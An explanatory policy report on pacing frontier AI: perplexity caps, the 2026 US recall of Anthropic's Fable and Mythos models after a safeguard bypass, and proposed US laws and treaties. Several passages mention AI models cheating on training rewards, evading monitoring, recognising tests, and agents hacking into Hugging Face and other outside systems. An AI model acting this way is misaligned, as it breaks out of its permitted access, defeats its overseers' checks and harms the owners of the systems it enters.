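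Perplexity also avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, a compute threshold may miss the new model, but its perplexity will be the same as the old one's. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a post by a METR employee, speaking personally, who called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

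A model with lower perplexity can be right less often. Suppose two models answer four yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so it gets all four right, with a perplexity of 1.96. The other gives 0.99 to three right answers and 0.4 to the fourth, so it gets one wrong, but its perplexity is only 1.27. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses the general case and finds that a model that becomes more confident gets a lower perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match.

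### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He praises Pachocki for publishing the data, shares Anthropic's own loss curve, and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

The most serious is that loss measures only pretraining, so it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares four OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal index of capability. The scores below appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and the losses in a post by another Chinese writer, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*

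| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the strongest of the four.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily evade a limit by changing how they train a model so that its loss gets worse but its abilities don't. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that never produces the letter Z gives every word containing one a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be very capable at nearly everything. An auditor would spot that trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about ambiguous changes made in good faith, such as a company starting to train its models to predict several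 tokens at once.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. A model that learns from rewards may learn to cheat to get them. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, though the problem is probably solvable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, a word with a probability of 1/16 has a perplexity of 16 if the model treats it as one token, but only 4 per token if the model splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each. Several OpenAI employees replied that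 adjusting for this is easy. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that the companies also test on different data, so for now their published curves can be compared in shape but not in height. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this by providing a shared set of test data.

### What a perplexity limit might achieve

Kaplan is right that a limit on loss would leave a large gap, and OpenAI's history confirms it. Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the company's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from outside pretraining. A limit just below GPT-4's successors would have looked strict but slowed the company very little. But pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the same limit would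 slow the company much more today.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates the gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same holds for closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, particularly since companies under a cap would work harder on everything the cap didn't limit.

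Larsen and colleagues would still welcome such a cap if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and improve the standard over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the cap stopped them from using on their largest models. Somebody could steal these methods, or a company could start using them all at once if the cap rose or the company broke the agreement. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly from AI itself, so the stock of unused methods could grow fast.

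Alongside loss, Kaplan would track three things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer than loss to what people fear, but they are harder to measure, and two of them depend on tests that a capable model might recognise. Larsen and colleagues would instead add limits on research into better pretraining methods, which would bring a voluntary agreement between companies close to the research ban in the draft treaty.

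## What the United States did without settled rules: the Mythos and Fable restrictions of 2026

By 2026 the federal government had put off nearly every detailed rule for the most capable AI models. President Trump had revoked the reporting duties Biden had imposed in January 2025. That May, the Commerce Department said it would rescind a Biden rule on AI exports because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Officials had to improvise when Anthropic's Mythos models alarmed them a year later.

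### From a limited release to a recall

In April 2026, instead of releasing Mythos Preview to the public, Anthropic shared it with selected partners, who used it to look for flaws in important software. By June it had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026).

Some officials wanted to examine such models before release. In May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a draft order that would have asked developers to share them at least 90 days before public release. Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of hacking ability. Taking part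 is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any mandatory licence. Agencies had 60 days to design the process.

Anthropic released its next model on June 9, long before that deadline. Trusted partners got Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's security safeguards. On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

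On June 26 Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

### How an export letter shut down a model at home

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for something that would not normally require one. The department has sent such letters fairly often to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers. Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

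The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so Anthropic needed a licence even for its own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. A company that sells chipmaking machines knows who its customers are, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, everyone lost access to both models, including the Americans who were still legally allowed to use them.

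The legal basis was unclear. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick twelve questions. They believed he had relied on a provision about "military intelligence end use" and asked what facts supported its use. They also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the law requires before officials control an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the department's letter and did not have to. Without that review, the department can issue such letters quickly, but fewer people can spot a mistake before they go out.

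### What Anthropic had to do

Nobody has published a standard that Anthropic had to meet. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The House members asked what criteria would end the restriction and who would decide. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote only that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would then return to general release.

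Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. In his letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick mentioned an assessment of "diversion risks", the chance that the technology would reach the wrong people. He also credited Anthropic with agreeing to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases. Bove (2026) reported that when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote of ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

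So Anthropic negotiated a repair, and other developers learned little about what their own models would have to do. Anthropic argued that no company can yet make a model that resists every attempt to bypass its safeguards. It said that if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall, hardly anyone could release a frontier model. Anthropic benefits from this argument, but the government has not explained what test it would apply instead.

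### The restriction on OpenAI

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners that the government had approved. Sam Altman told staff about the request on June 24, according to The Information. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got access on June 26.

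OpenAI described the limit as voluntary but said it would not have chosen to release the model this way. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and had not expected them to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The government dropped the restriction in time for a public release on July 9.

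The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a licensing system in all but name. That seems fair. The June 2 order says its voluntary process creates no licence, but export law gave officials a way to impose one. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

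### The government's account

Officials say they turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to act. The day after the order, Sacks wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the bypass and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by the IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". One report said a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter. Kessler would not confirm the call, but said the government had based the letter on its own evaluation of the risks.

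Anthropic's account is different. In the calls before the order, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. A source close to the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. The two sides' accounts of the timing are compatible if the hours of argument came before the 90-minute deadline, but they conflict on whether the government had explained its concern.

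On the technical dispute, Anthropic has offered more evidence than the government, which has not published its evaluation. Anthropic says several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the Commerce Department could not have recalled. But Anthropic was defending its own product. An official who had heard for two months how dangerous Mythos was, and then learned that its public version had a gap in its safeguards, had good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to check.

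### Why it went wrong

Without settled rules, nobody could say what evidence justified a recall or what would end one. The lack of rules explains less about why officials were alarmed, because they already had enough access. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping it attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. Biden's reporting duty would have sent officials the company's test results, which is less than they already had.

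The government did have specialists at CAISI, though the centre was small and had recently lost its director. Kessler said assessing models was their job, not his bureau's, but the public record does not show what they advised before June 12. If they already thought the original safeguards were strong, either nobody asked them or somebody overruled them. If they reached that view only after that date, a larger team might have reached it sooner.

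Political conflict probably mattered too. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Fortune (2026) describes growing animosity towards the company among Trump's technology advisers after a dispute over its Pentagon contract. Officials made a private request to OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order that took its models away from everyone. However, OpenAI had not yet released its model, and it agreed to the limits, so the difference in treatment is weak evidence of favouritism. The request to OpenAI does show that officials' worries about hacking were not just a pretext for punishing Anthropic.

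The most likely explanation combines all three. Officials had a real concern and no agreed way to measure it, and they distrusted the company that was telling them not to worry. Their distrust would have mattered less if there had been clear criteria, and even without criteria, the two sides might have agreed on a fix over the weekend if relations had been better.

### Whether rules written in 2024 would have helped

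The case for early rules would be stronger if the rules proposed or adopted at the time would have handled this episode well. The table compares three of them.

| Measure | What it would have offered | What it would have lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | The results of developers' safety tests | Any power to withdraw a model |
| California's SB 1047, as amended in 2024 | A court order against a release that created an unreasonable risk of a major cyberattack | A role for federal officials, or a way to judge how serious a bypass is |
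| Biden's AI export rule, published in January 2025 | Licences for sending the weights of the most capable closed models abroad | Control over foreigners who use a model through the internet |

SB 1047 does best because it listed cyberattacks among the harms it covered, two years before Mythos, and a judge would have heard both sides. Its general standard of unreasonable risk would still have made sense in 2026. But a judge would have had to decide whether a narrow bypass created such a risk, and in 2024 there was no agreed way to tell.

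Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a common scale for rating bypasses, work that started only after the recall. Anthropic proposes to score each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The bypass Amazon found would probably score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A scale written into a 2024 statute would have been guesswork, so the supporters of waiting were right on this point.

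They were less right about procedure. Without knowing what a future model could do, legislators could have decided in 2024 which official may order a recall, what reasons the official must give, how long the company has to respond and who hears an appeal. Anthropic called for much the same thing in its June 12 statement, which proposed a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days earlier, Amodei had proposed giving the government power to block dangerous models.

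### Whether improvisation worked well enough

There is a reasonable case that acting without settled rules worked. Officials acted three days after Fable's release, which no legislature could have done, and the public had the model back in under three weeks. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. GPT-5.6 reached the public after only 13 days of restrictions. A detailed statute might have taken longer to produce the same result, and a mistaken one would still be in force.

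But the shutdown also did harm. Allied governments that were already using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems lost it without warning. A week earlier, the administration had issued a memorandum to prevent any company from being able to cut off AI systems that American national security depends on. Just Security points out that the administration then made Anthropic cut off America's allies in the same way. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a country which depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The shutdown also undercut the administration's own programme to promote American AI exports, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless requests from programmers than the old one did.

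It is harder to say what the shutdown achieved. If the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, taking a product away from hundreds of millions of people for 19 days was a large overreaction. If the bypass was as serious as officials believed, they restored Fable rather quickly after a repair aimed at one known technique. Unless we know which was true, we can't take reassurance from the speed of the recovery.

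The mistake was also easy to undo. Fable ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so switching it off and back on both worked.

### Why the next case could be harder

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that governments that improvise will tend to fail, either because they overreact when a crackdown is their only tool or because no tool works any more. Both write from the Carnegie Endowment, and Phillips-Robins advised Biden's commerce secretary.

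Leicht and Phillips-Robins see signs of overreaction in how far an administration opposed to regulation moved in a few weeks. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, called for developers to prove models safe before release, as drugmakers must with new medicines. The shutdown followed soon after. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that if civilian agencies are too weak to respond, intelligence agencies and the military will take over. Both know their own fields but prefer secrecy and central control.

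They also fear "governance by streetlight", in which officials regulate whatever they happen to hear about. Anthropic publicised what Mythos could do and invited outsiders to test Fable's safeguards, and both models were then shut down. Executives at another company who discovered that their next model could help design a pathogen might keep quiet. That possibility is in tension with the authors' view that reviews before release should start out voluntary.

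With biology, the greater danger is being unable to respond in time. Companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used Mythos privately to find and patch flaws in their own software, and a few weeks' head start may have been enough. Nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen that quickly, so a government has to start on its defences before a model makes the threat urgent. Holding back one model gives it a little more time, but not much if a rival releases a similar one.

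Open models are harder to handle because users can remove their safeguards. The government let Fable return partly because of its safeguards, but testers would have to judge an open model as if it had none, and a very capable one might never pass. If officials have no suitable tests ready, security agencies could easily persuade political leaders to ban such models outright. If the leaders hesitate until after a model's release, a ban comes too late. Chip exports raise a similar problem, because a government short of computing power in a crisis cannot recall the chips it let companies sell abroad a year earlier.

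The argument's two claims, about overreaction and helplessness, are not equally well supported. The evidence for overreaction comes mostly from one administration's dealings with a company it disliked, and another government might react more calmly. The claim about helplessness has not yet been properly tested, but it depends much less on who is in office.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins acknowledge that many influential Republicans regard this as hypothetical. Even Sacks, who has dismissed most such fears, conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side". Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that people who dislike regulation should want the government to develop precise tools in advance, since officials facing a frightening model will act with or without them. They recommend that CAISI hire more staff and start on evaluations designed for open models, and that the government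 screen orders for synthetic DNA and monitor for new pathogens.

### What was in place by late 2026

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on August 4. It has not published the document. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Some companies at the meeting could read the text but not photograph it, so they have been working partly from memory.

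Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes much of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". One source said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know when they were making a frontier model. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

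Limiting employees' access would briefly restrict how a company uses a model internally, which few other American measures do. But the government encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which their staff may already have been using for months. The framework also excludes open models and specifies that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. This protects them from an improvised ban under the framework, but the framework includes no preparations for a dangerous open model.

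In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a kind of incident the framework did not cover. Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had hacked into outside systems three times. By September the framework still had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Companies also did not know how to start a review or who would examine their models.

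The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether participating developers could still share them with foreign governments. By December, Congress had not passed a law to replace it. A developer worried about a new model could at least take it to CAISI, which had tested Fable's safeguards and GPT-5.6. But if the government objected, the developer had no published standard to meet, and the Commerce Department could still send another private letter.

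## Laws that fix some matters now and leave others open

About a week before the Commerce Department restricted Fable, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a law to regulate such models, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), to collect comments. In July they introduced a narrower successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Both would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bills mostly specify what developers must report and who decides the rest, rather than how to make such a model safe.

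Legislators have several ways to divide a law like this. The table gives a real example of each.

| Device | Example | What legislators fix | Who can settle or change the rest | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General duty with technical standards | EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks | Independent experts draft a code of practice, which the Commission assesses | The first code took about nine months |
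| Delegated threshold | EU AI Act | A compute threshold, initially 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Three to six months after the Commission adopts a change |
| Scheduled review | California's SB 53 | The definitions of covered models and companies | The legislature, advised by the state's Department of Technology | Advice every year; a new law usually starts the next January |
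| Expiry date | June draft | Federal duties and limits on state law, for three years | Congress | Automatic, unless Congress renews them |
| Reserve power | FRONTIER Act | The grounds and procedure for an emergency order | The commerce secretary | At once, for up to 45 days at first |
| Licensed evaluators | June draft and FRONTIER Act | A model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks | Private evaluators, under a federal licence | Reports at least every six months |

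### Filling in a general duty

The EU's AI Act sets a duty to reduce systemic risk without specifying what engineers must do to meet it. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of a more detailed code of practice, with about a thousand participants. They published it in July 2025, two months late and three weeks before the duty began. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, while others have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Experts can revise the code without amending the Act, but they depend on the companies for technical knowledge and signatures, which gives the companies considerable influence over what the code requires.

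California's SB 53 leaves more to the developer. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with the law by publishing a "barebones" safety framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The June draft would let the Commerce Department set the "minimum quality" of such documents, along with thresholds and methods for assessing catastrophic risk. Bullock considers this power to write regulations the draft's main advantage over the state laws.

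Officials would need it, because the draft's test is very loose. It requires developers to reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company expects a model to bring $10 trillion in benefits and accepts a 10% chance that it does $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 trillion, so the model passes.

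Courts can also strike down regulations. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Under the June draft, evaluators could recommend fixes, but it isn't clear that a developer would have to adopt any. Bullock worries that if officials tried to close this gap with a regulation, judges might well reject it. Congress can therefore leave the content of a safety standard open, but it should state plainly that officials may enforce one.

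### Moving a threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, or add other measures of capability, to keep up with the technology. Parliament, by a majority of all its members, or the council of member states can block a change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes. That power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

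Congress could not copy this arrangement, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber can't overturn officials' decisions by a vote. Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so American legislators who let officials set a threshold give up more control than European ones do.

California's legislators kept the power to update the definitions in SB 53, but the law requires the state's Department of Technology to advise them on updates each year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover it. If legislators acted on the first report in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. They could also ignore the advice if they were busy with other matters.

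The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary for AI security raise its thresholds but not lower them. This protects smaller companies from gradually expanding regulation, but it is an odd choice when the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. If the under secretary found that a company could train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the only remedy would be to ask Congress for a new law. The bill also tells the under secretary to account for more efficient training and to cover whatever poses a catastrophic risk, but doing so could require lowering the thresholds, which the bill forbids.

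### Expiry dates and state laws

An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to renew a law, while a review only recommends what they should do. Under the June draft, the reporting duties, the licensing of evaluators and the limits on state law would end after three years. If Congress had passed it on January 1, 2027, developers would have had until January 2028 to publish their safety frameworks and hire evaluators. The first official advice to Congress would have been due on the same day as that deadline, too early to draw on much experience. Congress would have had at most two years of evidence before these provisions lapsed.

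The draft also set a fairly good default. If Congress let the law lapse, states could regulate AI development again, so companies that preferred one national law would have had a reason to support renewal.

But the legal mandate of CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have ended on the same date. Specialists are already hard to hire, and the prospect that their employer might close in three years would make it harder. An expiry date makes more sense for a restriction than for the centre that would judge whether the restriction still works.

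Laws can also expire by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, lapsed on September 30, 2025, as Congress failed to agree on a budget. It stayed lapsed for six weeks, although it had broad support. (The June draft would have renewed it.)

The limits on state law caused much of the opposition. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state leaders feared losing the ability to regulate AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported objections from industry, civil society and labor groups. The draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock points out that no earlier federal law overriding state laws uses that phrase, so nobody can predict how courts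 would read it. He thought the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed this part. Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes something at least as strong as the company's own framework.

Obernolte and Trahan did narrow it. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the Act targets. But the new bill has no expiry date, so if federal officials enforced it weakly, the states could not step in after three years.

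### Powers that wait for an emergency

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within another thirty. A final order would need written reasons and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it.

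Anthropic got none of this in June. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, so they could not send an export letter instead. An official could still say that a letter was about exports, not a catastrophe, and a court would have to decide whether that was true.

A provisional order could last 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable was offline. Courts could not review it in that time unless the developer raised a constitutional claim, so if the secretary then let the order lapse, most objections would never reach a judge. The secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order, but only if the department had already published methods for doing so, and an administration could avoid the assessment by never publishing those methods.

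The power also fits sudden dangers better than gradual ones. It would not cover a model that was rapidly improving its successors until that model threatened one of the listed harms, such as a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Officials who wanted to limit recursive self-improvement earlier would need another law.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had a reserve power to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine developers that refuse. But a power can go unused for years while the people who could use it well leave for better-paid jobs. Regular exercises on invented cases would help officials find out whether they can still run the tests and reach a decision in time.

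### Private evaluators with a public licence

By licensing private evaluators, legislators can fix who may judge a developer while leaving the methods open. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and how it would keep them up to date. If new technology made its methods obsolete, officials would have to revoke its licence. Few statutes deal with outdated methods this directly, although somebody would still have to notice that a test no longer works.

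Developers would choose their own evaluators and would be tempted to shop for lenient ones, a risk that worries Anthropic. Bullock expects the same problem under the Illinois law, which gives officials no explicit power to write rules for auditors. Federal rules on conflicts of interest could reduce this problem. But both federal texts would also protect evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so fear of losing their licence would have to be their main reason to be careful.

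The FRONTIER Act would require these assessments only from developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The duty would begin a year after officials licensed the first evaluator with capacity to take on a client. If they licensed nobody, the duty would never begin, and states could not impose a similar one. Every developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, but not whether the framework was good enough.

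LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### Directions without policies

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) leave still more open in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They ask how a person's political views should change if superintelligence is coming, without assuming that those views are right. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a space with an arrow at every point. Here each point is a political position, and the arrow shows which way to move from it.

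In this notation, someone who now gives an aim the emphasis X should give it f_Y(X) in special circumstances Y. In a simple case, f_Y adds the same amount to everyone's X. The method works only if the changes from X to f_Y(X) follow a pattern across ideologies. If every ideology called for its own unrelated change, f_Y would be only a "lookup table".

One of the policy directions Bostrom and colleagues propose concerns people who bear a risk without agreeing to it. In their example, a project to build superintelligence might kill everyone, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that fairness requires giving her a matching share of the benefits if the project goes well. A lawsuit afterwards can't help, because the victims would be dead. They therefore suggest compensating people for the risk itself, which they call the Risk Compensation Principle.

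Suppose, using invented figures, that the project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone and that a life counts as $1 million. Each person's share of the risk is then worth $1,000, or $8 trillion for eight billion people. A libertarian who doesn't care about equality, but thinks people should pay for the risks they impose on others, would move from sharing nothing to sharing $1,000 per person. A social democrat who already wanted to share $5,000 per person would move to $6,000. They would still disagree about how much to share, but both could vote for a law that guaranteed everyone a share and left the amount to be decided later.

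Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging people for the risks they create, without crediting them for benefits to others, could discourage worthwhile innovation. A more basic objection is that some people would refuse this gamble at any price, and paying them $1,000 does not mean they have consented.

The directions the paper recommends can also conflict. It favours both rapid progress and greater caution, and legislators can't tell from the directions alone how much of one to give up for the other. The directions are more useful for deciding what belongs in a law's general principles. For instance, the paper recommends that somebody be able to take drastic measures if they are needed to prevent a global catastrophe, which is an argument for creating reserve powers before anyone agrees on when to use them.

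### Two treaties

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments at first agreed only to freeze their use of five CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, at 1986 levels and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to have experts review the science at least every four years. If they could not reach consensus on deeper cuts, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of world consumption could impose them. Such a decision would bind every member after six months, without parliaments having to ratify it. In 1990 governments decided to phase out those CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Adding a new chemical to the list took longer, because each country had to ratify the change.

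The Montreal Protocol set detailed rules early and included a quick way to tighten them, but the comparison with AI fails in several ways. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever releases it, while the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a government that gives up superintelligence may fear that a rival will use it to dominate everyone else. Cheating on CFCs was also easier to detect and survive. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists measured the increase in the air and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Air sampling can't detect a secret training run, and a single run might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

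The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 fixed broad principles instead. No country may claim territory in space or put nuclear weapons in orbit, and governments are responsible for what their companies do there. Negotiators could agree on these principles without knowing what later rockets would look like. But they scheduled no reviews, an amendment binds only the countries that accept it, and the treaty has never been amended.

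Governments added agreements on liability and on registering spacecraft in the 1970s. They had less success with the Moon Agreement of 1979, which called for sharing the Moon's resources. None of the three countries that have launched their own astronauts has ratified it. In 2015 Congress gave American companies ownership of whatever they mine in space, and governments still disagree about whether the 1967 treaty allows that.

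The Outer Space Treaty's vague wording did little harm for decades because space mining was far away. An ambiguity in AI rules could matter within months. The superpowers also gave up little by signing the treaty in 1967, since neither was about to settle the Moon, whereas AI companies and their governments already expect large profits and military advantages. Other countries can also watch a rocket launch, but they can't see what a company is training in a data centre.

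An AI treaty could usefully copy the Montreal Protocol's scheduled reviews and its way of tightening limits without a new round of ratification. The protocol's voting rule would be harder to copy, because the United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives each of the two countries a veto.

### Britain's choice to start with principles

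On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

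There is a reasonable case for this order. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so a British law could do little about models they build and use at home. Companies might also keep their best models out of Britain to avoid its rules.

A parliamentary committee had nevertheless called for a bill in September. Burnham's party, Labour, promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The G20 decides by consensus and cannot bind its members. The AI principles it endorsed in 2019 did not stop the incidents of 2026. The new compact could be more specific, but it needs the support of both Washington and Beijing, and that will probably make it more general, like the Outer Space Treaty.

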